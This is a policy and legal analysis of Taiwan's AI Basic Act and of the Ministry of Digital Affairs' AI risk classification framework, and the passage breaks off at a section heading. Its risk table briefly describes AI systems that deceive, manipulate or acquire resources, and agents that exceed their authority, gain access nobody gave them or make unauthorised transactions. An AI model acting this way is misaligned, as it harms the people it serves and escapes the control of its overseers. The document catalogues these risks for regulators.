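# Taiwan's AI Basic Act: the risk classification framework and the role of the Ministry of Digital Affairs

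## The AI Basic Act and the dispute over who should be in charge

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法, which some official English pages translate as "Fundamental Act") is a law of 20 articles that sets principles for how the government handles AI and assigns tasks to public bodies. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, the day it was promulgated. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body for science policy, is the law's "competent authority". The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which covers telecommunications, information, cybersecurity, the internet and communications, is responsible for writing a framework for classifying AI risks. It issued the framework on 7 July 2026, according to *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026) from CNA, the national news agency.

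The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, had not planned this split. Ten months before the vote, it moved the whole bill from the NSTC to MODA. The opposition parties, which together hold a majority in parliament, then wrote the NSTC into the law by name.

### What a basic law does

A basic law in Taiwan sets policy principles and directs the government, leaving enforceable duties to other statutes. The promulgated text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), follows that pattern. The subject of almost every article is "the government" or a particular public body. Officials must respect seven principles, including human autonomy, privacy and accountability. They must also fund AI development, teach people about AI, open up public data and help workers who lose their jobs to it. The text contains no fines, licences or offences. Article 5 comes nearest to a duty on business. It requires warnings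 on AI products or systems that regulators identify as high-risk, but sets no penalty for leaving them out.

Because the Act has no penalties, 章 (2026), a law teacher at Soochow University, classes it as soft law in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on the Act and intellectual property. 章 groups it with the approaches of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, and contrasts it with those of the European Union and South Korea, whose AI statutes carry penalties. Article 5 lists harms that the government should prevent, from injury and damage to property to false advertising. Under Article 16, regulators restrict or ban such uses "in accordance with law", so the ban and the punishment have to come from another statute. 章 sees a larger defect than the missing penalties in the Act's failure to spell out what rights people have when others develop or use AI, which leaves much of the Act merely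 declaratory.

The Act also has less power over other statutes than Article 11 suggests. Under that article, when rules bearing on AI conflict with other rules, officials should give priority to new technologies and services, provided they keep to the seven principles. The clause came from legislators' bills and was not in the cabinet's. 章 doubts that it changes much, because Taiwan's general statute on legislation has a specific law prevail over a general one and makes no exception for basic laws. On that reading, copyright law, for example, applies to AI as before until parliament amends it. Whoever administers the Act would then oversee a set of principles, without the power to override other laws, which would make the dispute over who should be in charge less important.

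A competent authority (主管機關) is the body a statute makes responsible for administering it. A sector regulator (目的事業主管機關) is the ministry or commission in charge of a given industry or activity, such as the financial or health regulator. Under the first paragraph of Article 2 of the Act, the NSTC is the competent authority at national level, and city and county governments have that role locally. The second paragraph assigns every matter within a sector regulator's remit to that regulator. For copyright and patents, for example, 章 says the Ministry of Economic Affairs, acting through its intellectual property office, would review the law and propose changes, even though the NSTC is the competent authority.

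### From the NSTC's draft to the vote

Legislators proposed AI legislation before the government did. According to 章, a group of 21 legislators under Hsu Yu-jen (許毓仁) proposed the first bill in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) proposed a second in September 2022. The NSTC announced its own plan for a basic law in November 2023, as Chuang and Ke reported in *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?* for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. It published a draft on 15 July 2024, a date confirmed by MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. Public consultation opened that day, and comments were being processed by 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet for review on 22 October.

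The cabinet changed course on 26 February 2025 and instructed MODA to take over the bill. According to 章, the reasons were that uses of AI touch on national security, that managing high-risk AI touches on people's rights, and that MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. MODA was to steer the bill through parliament and later interpret its articles.

MODA revised the NSTC's draft rather than writing a new one. Its minister, Huang Yen-nun (黃彥男), told a parliamentary committee that the draft was already with the cabinet and that MODA had amended some articles after two meetings, according to 吳, a reporter for the financial news site Anue.

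Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), a legislator from the Kuomintang (KMT), the larger opposition party, took the initiative in parliament. He chaired the education and culture committee that session and held a first public hearing on the law on 16 April 2025. On 14 May, before any cabinet bill existed, two committees sat jointly to take questions on seven legislators' bills, with Ko's listed first. The government and opposition camps soon disagreed over how to review the bills, according to Chuang and Wang's *Government, opposition legislators disagree over AI bill review process*. The number of rival versions eventually reached 14, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*.

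These versions differed on substance as well as on who should be in charge. Wan Mei-ling's (萬美玲) version made the protection of intellectual property a founding principle, which the final Act leaves out. Hsu Yu-chen's (許宇甄) version would have had the central competent authority write rules on the fair use of material for AI development, a regulatory power that the NSTC did not get.

The cabinet approved its own bill on 28 August 2025, one day before the parliamentary session ended. Accounts of MODA's role in the bill disagree. According to PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps*, the bill designated MODA as the competent authority. According to a client alert from the law firm K&L Gates, *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025), MODA would coordinate other agencies and would itself have to issue rules restricting harmful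 uses.

Neither description fits the bill's articles. Two Taiwanese law firms summarised them one by one, in TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025) and Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*. Article 1 stated the purpose, Article 2 defined AI, and Article 3 listed the principles. Later articles covered promotion, risk, liability, labour and data, and Article 17 dealt with the starting date. No article named a competent authority. 章 confirms that the cabinet left one out and adds that this is usual for a basic law. Article 9 had MODA create the risk framework and left the rules, and any bans, to the regulators.

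The confusion is understandable, because the bill gave MODA much of a competent authority's work without the title. Besides the framework, Article 16 gave MODA a role in the period before ministries had updated their own laws. Where existing law had a gap, regulators were to consult MODA on how to interpret and apply the rules (Tseng and Cheng, 2025, *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*).

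The final vote came on 23 December. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reports that KMT and TPP legislators passed the clause naming the NSTC over the objections of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which holds the presidency and the cabinet but only a minority of seats. Both MODA and the NSTC had told the committees that some of the opposition's provisions were inadvisable. The opposition held its contested clauses over for negotiation in the full chamber, then used its majority to keep them.

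### The arguments on each side

The opposition's case for the NSTC is hard to find in its own words. 章 links the designation to six legislators' bills, including Ko's. But when Ko presented his bill on 14 May, in the session recorded in the Legislative Yuan's *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025), he argued for a committee under the premier to "pull together" AI work across ministries, and he spent more of his time on a national store of training data. He gave no reason for preferring the NSTC to MODA, either then or in the remarks after the vote that TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025) reported.

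The opposition could have argued that the NSTC had drafted the law, had run the consultation on it, and was already promoting a Taiwanese language model. But the NSTC had not asked for the role. According to Chuang and Ke's report, its position while the bill was still waiting at the cabinet was that the new law would designate no competent authority. The opposition made a good case for central coordination, but a much weaker one for having the NSTC do it.

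The DPP objected that basic laws traditionally name no competent authority. 章 describes the same convention, so the claim seems accurate. The convention has some logic, since putting one ministry in charge is awkward when a statute's duties fall on all of them. But it does not bind parliament, and the objection is weaker because somebody has to advise on what the Act means while other laws are amended to match it. The cabinet's own bill had picked MODA for that. In practice, then, the parties were choosing between two bodies for the same advisory work, whether or not the chosen one was named the competent authority.

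The DPP's position rested on the cabinet's view that risk management and data governance belong to MODA. This view is fairly persuasive on risk, because MODA had set up a centre for testing AI products and systems and was drafting the risk framework while the bill was still in progress. The NSTC does not appear to have been doing comparable work.

MODA's record on data is weaker. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other public bodies, looked into the shortage of traditional Chinese text for training language models. Its *調查報告* found that MODA had been slow to devise a policy and had not made full use of its existing open-data system. The team behind TAIDE, the language model that the NSTC was promoting, had to gather its own material and ended up with 58 public-sector datasets, only two of which were available in full on the government's open-data platform. The Control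 Yuan treated data governance as MODA's responsibility, which supports the cabinet's view of whose job it was. But it also faulted the cabinet for failing to coordinate and supervise, the problem Ko's committee was meant to address.

Other critics objected to the arrangement as a whole. Chuang and Kuo listed their concerns: overlapping bodies, an unclear boundary between the basic law and the statutes that would implement it, and a loss of flexibility from choosing a competent authority so early. They also asked whether MODA or the NSTC would manage the secondary rules.

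The point about flexibility is sound. In February 2025 the cabinet moved responsibility for the bill from one body to another with a single instruction. Now that Article 2 names the NSTC, replacing it would require an amendment, which needs a majority in parliament.

Overlap between the NSTC and MODA was less of a problem in the first half-year than the critics feared. The NSTC took on the national development guidelines and MODA the risk framework. When parliament passed the Act, it also adopted a resolution demanding assessments of AI's impact on children, human rights and gender. CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026) reported in July that MODA had published all three. MODA has therefore done much of the work, even though the NSTC is the authority in charge. There is no public example yet of a regulator getting different advice from the two bodies, which would be a harder test of the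 arrangement.

### The National AI Strategy Special Committee

Article 6 requires the cabinet to set up a National AI Strategy Special Committee (國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會) above both bodies. Ko wanted this committee, and 章 traces it to Ko's bill and Hsu Yu-chen's. The premier convenes it, and its members are scholars, representatives of industry and civil groups, ministers without portfolio, agency heads and the heads of city and county governments. It coordinates, promotes and supervises AI affairs nationwide and adopts the national AI development guidelines. It must meet at least once a year, and also in an emergency. The NSTC provides the secretariat.

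The cabinet had been reluctant, arguing in a written report to parliament in May 2025 that existing cross-ministry arrangements could deal with a sudden AI incident. It already ran a series of coordination meetings on digital law under three ministers without portfolio, with separate groups for AI legislation, personal data, data innovation and digital services. Critics feared that the new committee would duplicate this work. 章 expects the committee to take over some of it, which would reduce the overlap but not remove it.

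Sources differ on when the committee was established. Chung (2026), in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*, wrote in the Taipei Times that the cabinet had "announced the establishment" of the committee on 21 May 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026), covering the same cabinet meeting, said the cabinet "will establish" it. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan to launch AI strategy committee for coordinating AI governance* also used the future tense. It is safest to treat 21 May as the date of the announcement. The first firm date for the committee's work is 23 June, when it held its opening meeting.

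Premier Cho Jung-tai chaired that meeting. It set a goal of "sovereign AI" built on local data and democratic values, with demonstration projects in education, medicine, finance and justice, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026). Committee members Chiang Wan-an, the mayor of Taipei, and Lu Shiow-yen, the mayor of Taichung, did not attend, according to *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (陳, 2026). Both belong to the KMT, whose legislators had insisted on the committee.

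### Who holds which power

| Article | Body | Power or task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | NSTC | Central competent authority |
| 2 | City and county governments | Local competent authorities |
| 2 | Sector regulators | Handle whatever falls within their own remit |
| 5 | Central sector regulators | Identify high-risk applications, after consulting MODA |
| 5 | MODA and other agencies | Provide or recommend tools for testing AI |
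| 6 | Special Committee, under the premier | Coordinates and supervises AI affairs; adopts the national guidelines |
| 6 | NSTC | Secretariat of the committee |
| 16 | MODA | Promotes the risk framework; helps regulators write their rules |
| 16 | Sector regulators | Write risk-based rules following the framework, where needed |
| 18 | All government bodies | Revise their own laws and measures within two years |
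| 18 | Central sector regulators | Interpret the Act where existing law has a gap, after consulting the NSTC |

The clearest change from the cabinet's bill is in the last row. Under the bill, regulators would have consulted MODA about gaps in the law, but under the Act they consult the NSTC. The designation in Article 2 therefore had a practical but narrow effect. MODA kept the risk framework, and it describes its role under the Act in much the same terms as before the vote. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* lists the framework, testing tools and data sharing as the ministry's tasks.

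The NSTC can demand little of MODA directly. When MODA is the sector regulator and its existing rules have a gap, Article 18 requires it to consult the NSTC before interpreting the Act, but the Act does not specify who prevails if the two disagree. The NSTC also drafts the national guidelines and prepares the committee's business, so it can bring a matter involving MODA to the premier. The committee can then supervise MODA, and the premier, as head of the cabinet, can give the ministry instructions.

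Article 16 assigns the risk framework and the job of helping regulators to MODA by name. No article lets the NSTC approve, amend or block the framework, set a deadline for it, or direct the help that MODA gives to regulators. After the Act passed, MODA revised its draft framework to match. According to its 2026 work report, *數位發展部業務概況報告*, the ministry planned to submit the draft to the Executive Yuan for approval and then publish it.

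## How the framework sorts and records AI risks

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) sent its draft of the framework (人工智慧風險分類框架) to the Executive Yuan in March 2026, according to the ministry's English web page, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*. CNA reported that version 1.0 took effect on the day of its release in July. The framework is short and consists mainly of a four-step procedure, a list of 20 kinds of risk and a checklist for regulators to fill in.

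### Legal status and scope

Article 16 of the Act, which makes MODA responsible for the framework, also requires the ministry to refer to international standards and connect the framework with practice abroad. Regulators must follow the framework when they write risk-based rules, but they have to write such rules only where they are necessary to manage AI risks. This is a little circular, because the obvious way for a regulator to decide whether its field needs rules is to go through the framework's steps.

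*MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng and Cheng) points out that the framework does not directly bind anyone outside government. *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng) adds that companies will be bound by whatever rules and policies regulators later base on it. MODA's web page likewise leaves final responsibility with the regulators, who are to turn the framework into enforceable rules for their own fields. For now, a company can use the list of risks to guess what its regulator will look at, and MODA advises companies to read that list first.

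The duty is fairly weak even for regulators. The framework sets no deadline for finishing a checklist and does not require regulators to publish the results or send them to MODA.

The framework covers civilian uses of AI and leaves military ones to defence law, although one of MODA's examples of serious harm is a major defence decision system whose algorithm nobody can audit. Article 19 of the Act covers the government's own use of AI. It requires public bodies to assess the risks, but not necessarily by MODA's method.

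### The 20 risk types

MODA sorts the risks into three groups. Group A covers defects in the technical design of an AI system, group B covers problems that arise once people are using it, and group C covers effects on society and the environment.

| Code | Risk type | What MODA has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Flawed algorithms, contaminated training data or hardware faults that let outsiders in |
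| A2 | Lack of transparency or explainability | Decisions that people cannot understand, challenge or correct |
| A3 | Behaviour departing from human intent and social values | Badly set goals that produce unexpected results |
| A4 | Dangerous capabilities | Deception, manipulation, acquiring resources, developing new abilities |
| A5 | Harm to privacy and breaches of data protection law | Unlawful or insecure use of personal data in training |
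| A6 | Infringement of intellectual property | Unlicensed training material; output too similar to existing works |
| A7 | Unfair discrimination or bias | Unequal results by ethnicity, sex, age and so on |
| A8 | False or misleading information | Errors, especially from large language models |
| B1 | Over-reliance and unsafe use | Acting on medical, legal or financial advice unchecked; emotional dependence |
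| B2 | Loss of human autonomy | Handing important decisions to AI |
| B3 | Generation of illegal content | Child sexual exploitation, hate speech, incitement, false advertising |
| B4 | Fraud and abuse of deepfakes | Faked voices, images and identities |
| B5 | Use in cyberattacks | Automated attacks that need little expertise |
| B6 | AI agents exceeding their authority | Agents that drift from instructions or gain access nobody gave them |
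| C1 | Unbalanced competition between companies and countries | A race that puts undertested products on the market |
| C2 | Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | A few organisations controlling the most influential technology |
| C3 | Greater inequality and worse jobs | Automation, lower job quality, strained labour relations |
| C4 | Loss of value in human creative work | Mass imitation that undercuts news, art and music |
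| C5 | Environmental harm | Electricity use and emissions from data centres |
| C6 | Cognitive warfare and information sovereignty | Organised manipulation of public debate and elections |

A3 concerns systems whose designers or operators set the objective slightly wrong. Such a system can pursue its objective in ways that its developers did not intend or that society finds unacceptable, and the result may be hard to correct. A simple example would be a video service whose software maximises viewing time and so keeps recommending distressing clips.

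A4 concerns what a system can do, whatever its goal. According to MODA, designers may build a dangerous ability into a system, or the system may develop it by itself or learn it from its surroundings. The harm then comes from someone misusing the ability or from people losing control of the system. MODA's examples include an AI that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances, and an automated system that runs out of control and causes an industrial or traffic accident.

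B6 covers agents, AI systems that plan a task, use outside tools and keep working without a person directing each step. MODA describes two ways they can go wrong. If an agent's goal is incomplete or its environment changes, it may gradually drift from its instructions and gain access to systems beyond its authority. Several agents working together may also trigger a chain reaction that neither developers nor users expected, too quickly for anyone to intervene. MODA's examples include an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions.

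C6 covers the use of generated text, automated accounts and deepfakes to interfere with public discussion, elections and policymaking. The concern is that AI makes such manipulation much cheaper and so weakens public trust in democracy. "Information sovereignty" appears in the heading, but MODA's description does not explain the term.

The types overlap a good deal. An agent that obtains access it should not have could go under A3, A4 or B6. A deepfake of a politician could go under B4, which includes manipulating public opinion, or under C6. C1 is the least clearly drawn type. MODA defines it as a race to release AI before testing is complete, but its examples of serious harm concern dependence on a few suppliers, which seems closer to C2. Overlap matters little within one checklist, since a regulator can mark several types for the same use. It would matter more if someone added up the results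 across ministries, because two regulators could record the same problem under different codes.

### Listing uses and identifying risks

Regulators list the uses of AI in their field, identify the risks of each use, assess how serious those risks are, and respond to them. A checklist in the framework's first appendix covers all four steps.

The regulator first gathers information on AI uses that already exist in the industries it oversees and those that companies plan to introduce. The form has three boxes for each use. The first is for its purpose and how it works in practice. The second is for the technology, such as a language model or speech recognition, and any key facts about where the data comes from and where the system runs. The third is for the people involved, including developers, the companies or agencies that deploy the system, its users, and affected third parties.

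MODA does not specify how broad a "use" should be. A financial regulator could enter all AI in lending as one use, or list credit scoring, fraud detection and customer service separately. Listing them separately creates more work, because the regulator must repeat the remaining steps for every use. Ten uses would mean 200 judgements on risk types. MODA recommends discussing these judgements with stakeholders throughout.

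In the second step, the regulator marks whether the use involves each of the 20 types, with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" means that the use, by its nature, contains no source of that risk. "No" means that the risk could be connected with the use but falls below the threshold for identification. For example, a credit-scoring model trained only on a bank's own repayment records would probably get "not applicable" for A6, since it neither learns from other people's creative works nor produces any. For C3, the regulator might enter "no" if the model could replace only a handful of loan officers.

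The distinction is useful because a "no" leaves a record of a possible risk that officials can review when the technology or the market changes. But the framework does not define the threshold, and it makes an explanation optional. A regulator also has to roughly assess the risk before entering "no", even though assessment is meant to be a later step.

At the assessment stage, the regulator must judge inherent risk, meaning the risk before counting any law or safeguard that reduces it. MODA does not repeat that instruction for the identification stage. A regulator could therefore enter "no" at that stage because existing law already keeps a risk low, and the risk would never reach the assessment stage. Requiring a written reason for every "no" would largely solve this problem.

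If the answer is "yes", the regulator decides in the third step whether the use could cause serious harm and is therefore high-risk. The rest of the form is for comparing the risk with existing rules and recording any new measures.

### How closely it follows international standards

The Act's wording on standards is loose. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, translates it as a duty to "refer to international standards or norms" and promote an "internationally interoperable" framework. MODA's web page uses stronger wording, describing the framework as "aligned with international standards".

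Version 1.0 lists two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but only as resources for industry self-regulation. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and companies can be certified against it. The framework does not mention the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

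The sequence of steps nevertheless resembles all three. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation establishes the context, identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, and then treats them, which is close to MODA's procedure. NIST divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. MODA's first two steps correspond roughly to "map", its assessment to "measure" and its response to "manage". MODA's procedure has no real counterpart to "govern", which covers who inside an organisation is accountable for the work. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires risk assessment and treatment, but an organisation has to justify leaving out any of the standard's listed controls, whereas a Taiwanese regulator can mark a risk "not applicable" without giving a reason.

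These similarities are fairly general, since most risk management follows a similar order. The bigger difference is that the ISO standards and NIST's framework are for organisations that manage their own AI, while MODA's procedure is for ministries surveying whole industries. Version 1.0 does not mention any credit for companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. This part of the framework refers to the ISO and NIST documents, but describing it as "aligned" with them is generous.

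*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from MIT, is a much closer international match for the list of types. It collects risks from published classifications and sorts them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. MODA cites no source for its list, but several of its headings are almost literal translations of those subdomains. Examples are "overreliance and unsafe use" (B1 in MODA's list), "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" (A4), "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" (C2) and "increased inequality and decline in employment quality" (C3). Five of the repository's six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains reappear as C1 to C5. The repository also helps explain the odd definition of C1, because its "competitive dynamics" subdomain is also about a race that leads to unsafe releases. MODA very likely drew on the repository, directly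 or through another document.

MODA adapted the list by adding intellectual property as a separate type, linking illegal content to Taiwanese statutes, and including agents that exceed their authority, a risk with no direct equivalent in the 2024 repository. It left out "governance failure" and "AI welfare and rights", which a sector regulator could do little about.

Leaving out "lack of capability or robustness" is harder to defend. A scanner that misses tumours because it is inaccurate doesn't clearly fit any of the 20 types. A regulator could interpret A8 broadly enough to cover it, but MODA wrote that type mainly for language models. Article 4 of the Act lists robustness as a principle, so one would expect the framework to include it.

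### Kinds of harm instead of levels of risk

The Chinese title uses 分類 (sorting into kinds) rather than 分級 (grading into levels). *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese site for software developers, reports that MODA's deputy minister Isabel Hou (侯宜秀) has publicly stressed that the choice was deliberate and sets Taiwan apart from the European Union, whose AI statute has four levels of risk. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the document, which does not rank its 20 types by seriousness or attach a fixed set of duties to any of them.

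The government had earlier leaned towards sorting risks by level. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, describes a government draft of the Act that would have had agencies use the framework for "tiered" management. The Act as passed uses the term "risk-based" instead.

The main argument for the change is that an AI system's danger depends heavily on where people use it. The same language model may be harmless in a shop and dangerous in an emergency ward, and a health regulator can judge the second case better than a ministry drawing up a general scale. Taiwan News reported that Hou made a similar argument while the bill was before parliament, saying that regulators would be able to set rules for particular technologies and uses. 郭戎晉's study of the EU statute, *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*, warns that comprehensive regulation can fit badly with what it regulates and have unforeseen side effects.

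Business groups commented on the Act before the framework existed, and their views differed. AmCham Taiwan's *Approaching Smarter AI Regulations* (2024) reported that the chamber's committees wanted flexible, principle-based and risk-based regulation rather than prescriptive rules. It also relayed criticism that the NSTC's draft took a one-size-fits-all approach. MODA's method addresses both points reasonably well.

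In November 2025, the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan called for comprehensive AI legislation, including safeguards against unilateral adverse decisions about employees, Focus Taiwan reported. It also warned that creators' rights would stay vulnerable unless the authorities amended the Copyright Act. The framework has risk types for discrimination, job quality, intellectual property and creative work, so regulators can record these concerns, but recording them gives no protection until a regulator or parliament acts.

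A published scale of risk levels would let a company look up its product and get at least a rough idea of its duties. Without one, a company in Taiwan has to wait for its regulator, and a company that sells the same recruitment software to banks and hospitals may get two different answers.

The framework still relies partly on degrees of risk. Regulators have to separate high-risk uses from the rest, and they may consider requiring prior review once a risk reaches "a certain degree", which MODA does not define. Each regulator will in effect set part of its own scale. That is tolerable for a medical device with one regulator, but a weakness for general-purpose products that many industries buy.

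Group C fits the method least well, because a regulator fills in the checklist one use at a time and the harms in this group mostly build up across many uses. MODA's example for C5 is large-scale AI training that raises electricity demand enough to affect national carbon targets. No single bank's chatbot does that, so a financial regulator could reasonably enter "no" for each one. If every other regulator did the same, no form would record the combined effect. The repository's categories were meant to organise research on AI risk as a whole, which helps explain why some of them work poorly as questions about one product.

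### Revising the list

MODA presents the 20 types as the risks known at this stage. It promises to review them regularly in light of new research and changes to international standards, and may add, amend or delete types. Regulators should also watch for unlisted risks, and the checklist ends with a free-text section for anything that does not fit the main table.

There should be plenty of material. *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the MIT AI Risk Repository contained more than 1,700 coded risks by December 2025, after an update that added about 200 categories.

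The framework sets no interval for the reviews and no procedure for consulting the public on changes. Its summary refers people with concerns about AI to a passage on how stakeholders can take part, but that passage only endorses cooperation with industry, academia and other fields, without giving a contact or a procedure.

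## What counts as high-risk, and who is liable

The Act attaches two consequences to high-risk AI but never defines the term. Article 5 requires high-risk products and systems to carry warnings, and Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk applications and how people can get redress. Liao Chien-yu (廖建瑜), a presiding judge at the Taiwan High Court, wrote in *醫療領域人工智慧之規範模式選擇* (2026), an article on medical AI, that the Act leaves unclear whether all diagnostic AI is high-risk, or whether tools that only assist a doctor also count. MODA defined the term six months later, in the third step of its framework.

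### Six protected interests

Under the framework, a regulator must treat a use of AI as high-risk if it could cause serious harm to national security, people's basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. MODA bases this test on the harms listed in Article 5 and on the legislative note that officially explains Article 17.

Article 5 and MODA's checklist do not match exactly. Article 5 covers bodily injury and loss of liberty, as well as discrimination, false advertising and misleading information that break the law. MODA puts bodily freedom, liberty, privacy and equality under basic rights. It adds the rights in human rights conventions that Taiwan has made part of its own law, such as the UN convention on discrimination against women. False advertising is not a separate item on the checklist, so a regulator would probably have to enter it as harm to property or social order.

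If any one of the 20 risk types could cause serious harm to any one of the six interests, the whole use is high-risk. Tseng's *AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the Act as dividing AI into high-risk and non-high-risk, and the framework does the same. It has no middle category with lighter duties, although regulators can still take measures against smaller risks.

The framework's second appendix gives examples of serious harm for each risk type, but regulators still have to judge each case because MODA does not define "serious" by a number of victims or a sum of money. They must also consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are, so an error that is a nuisance to most people could count as serious if it mainly affects people with disabilities.

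### Judging the risk without the safeguards

The possibility of harm is enough, even if nobody has been harmed. Regulators assess inherent risk, so they do not consider existing laws and safeguards at this stage.

This stops a regulator from dismissing a danger by pointing to a law that nobody enforces or a safety feature that a company could later remove. The drawback is that a company cannot get its product out of the high-risk category by making it safer.

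MODA tells regulators to judge an application by its objective characteristics and to ignore technical measures that reduce its risk, but the two are hard to tell apart. For example, a recruitment program might hide applicants' names and photographs from the model that scores them. This feature could count as a characteristic of the program or as a safeguard added to it. Treating it as a safeguard is stricter and fits the purpose of the rule better, because an employer could switch the feature off.

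### An AI that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer uses software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and passes the 20 with the highest scores to a manager. The regulator would probably be the Ministry of Labour, which would enter "yes" for A7, unfair discrimination or bias, in the identification step. If the developer trained the software on the employer's past recruits, and most of them were men, the software may have learned to score men higher.

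In its 2025 opinion on AI and human rights in Taiwan, *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書*, the National Human Rights Commission noted that Amazon had stopped using a recruitment system that favoured men's CVs. The commission also described interview software that misreads the faces of people with Down syndrome or a cleft lip.

The ministry then has to decide whether the software could cause serious harm. Taiwan's Employment Service Act and Gender Equality in Employment Act still apply when an employer uses AI. MODA confirmed this in two of the impact assessments that parliament had demanded, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026) on human rights and *AI 應用發展性別影響評估報告* (2026) on gender. But the ministry has to disregard both laws here, along with the manager's review and any tests for bias. Without those safeguards, the program could reject qualified people because of their sex or a disability, for every vacancy the employer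 fills. The appendix gives systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights, so the ministry should answer "yes", which makes the use high-risk.

In the next step, the ministry considers existing law again and records whether current measures cover the risk fully, partly, barely or not at all. "Partly" seems the likely answer. MODA's human rights assessment points out that algorithmic discrimination may be spread over many individual decisions, which makes it harder to notice and prove than traditional discrimination. Even if the ministry answered "fully", the use would remain high-risk, and the warnings and liability rules would still apply.

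### The electricity used to train AI

The definition works much less well for MODA's example of serious environmental harm, AI training that uses enough electricity to affect national carbon targets.

Training a model is certain to use some extra electricity, whereas hiring software may or may not cause harm. Whether training counts as high-risk therefore depends on whether the effect is "serious", and MODA gives no figure for that. Training also takes place before anyone uses the model, and Article 17 exempts research and development at that stage, so the liability rules might not apply to the activity that causes the harm.

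The warnings and compensation that come with a high-risk label would not help much with energy use either, because a warning saves no electricity and there is no identifiable victim to compensate. A regulator can reasonably record energy use as a risk, but rules on electricity and emissions are a better way to deal with it.

### Whether the test takes in too much

The test has no minimum probability, so read literally it covers a wide range of systems. For example, the appendix lists wrong disaster guidance that leads to deaths or injuries as serious harm, and almost any general chatbot could give someone wrong advice during an earthquake.

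MODA did consider likelihood in its human rights assessment, which it completed in March 2026, four months before it issued the framework. Experts and agencies returned 38 questionnaires, rating 18 scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. MODA multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 25. Cyberattacks made easier by AI ranked first with 19.11, and intellectual property ranked last with 13.39. Bias and discrimination ranked 14th with 14.87, and AI's energy use ranked 15th with 14.78.

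These scores measure how worried the respondents were about human rights, and MODA warned against using them to decide what needs regulating. Still, they suggest that adding a probability rating alone would not have solved the problem, because the hiring and energy cases received nearly the same score despite being very different.

MODA relies on other limits on what counts as high-risk. Regulators judge each use separately, so a chatbot that recommends films does not become high-risk because another chatbot answers emergency calls. This is the most useful limit if regulators define uses narrowly.

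Regulators can also answer "hard to judge" when deciding whether serious harm is possible. They then have to monitor the use, collect data and comments from the people concerned, and assess it again in their next review. That suits a new technology whose effects are still unknown, but not a harm that is clearly possible though very unlikely, like the bad earthquake advice. Regulators could also use this answer to avoid applying the label, because the framework sets no date for the next review.

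The framework requires regulators to respond proportionately and to weigh what society would lose by not using AI. They therefore have discretion over additional measures such as permits, but the warnings and liability rules apply automatically once an AI application is classified as high-risk.

As written, the test is too broad. This matters fairly little while the consequences of meeting the test are mild, but people will stop reading warnings if nearly every AI product carries one. MODA could narrow the test to reasonably foreseeable harm.

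### How much say MODA has

The second paragraph of Article 5 covers AI "products or systems" that the central sector regulator identifies as high-risk applications after consulting MODA. Article 17 covers "applications" of high-risk AI and places the duty on "the government" as a whole. It does not mention MODA or specify who identifies those applications.

The framework treats high-risk uses under Article 5 and Article 17 as one category. Once a regulator finds that a use is high-risk under Article 17, it must also require warnings under Article 5. But MODA's instructions for this step leave out the consultation with MODA that Article 5 requires, and the checklist has no space to record it. A regulator could therefore complete the checklist and apply the label without consulting MODA. That might be valid under Article 17, but it would not meet the condition in Article 5. The safest course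 is to consult MODA before applying the label.

Even then, the Act requires only consultation, and it does not give MODA a veto or specify what happens if the ministry objects. MODA has more influence through the test it wrote than through its opinion on any particular product.

The difference between products and applications also affects where warnings should appear. Employers might use a language model to rank applicants while shops use the same model to write product descriptions. Only the first use is high-risk, but the warning has to go on a product or system. The Act does not specify whether that means the model, the recruitment software built on it or the employer's application page. Under the framework, regulators are to require warnings from the businesses they oversee, which suggests that the employer or recruitment firm would be responsible. That would make sense, since job applicants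 never see the software's packaging.

### What Article 17 requires

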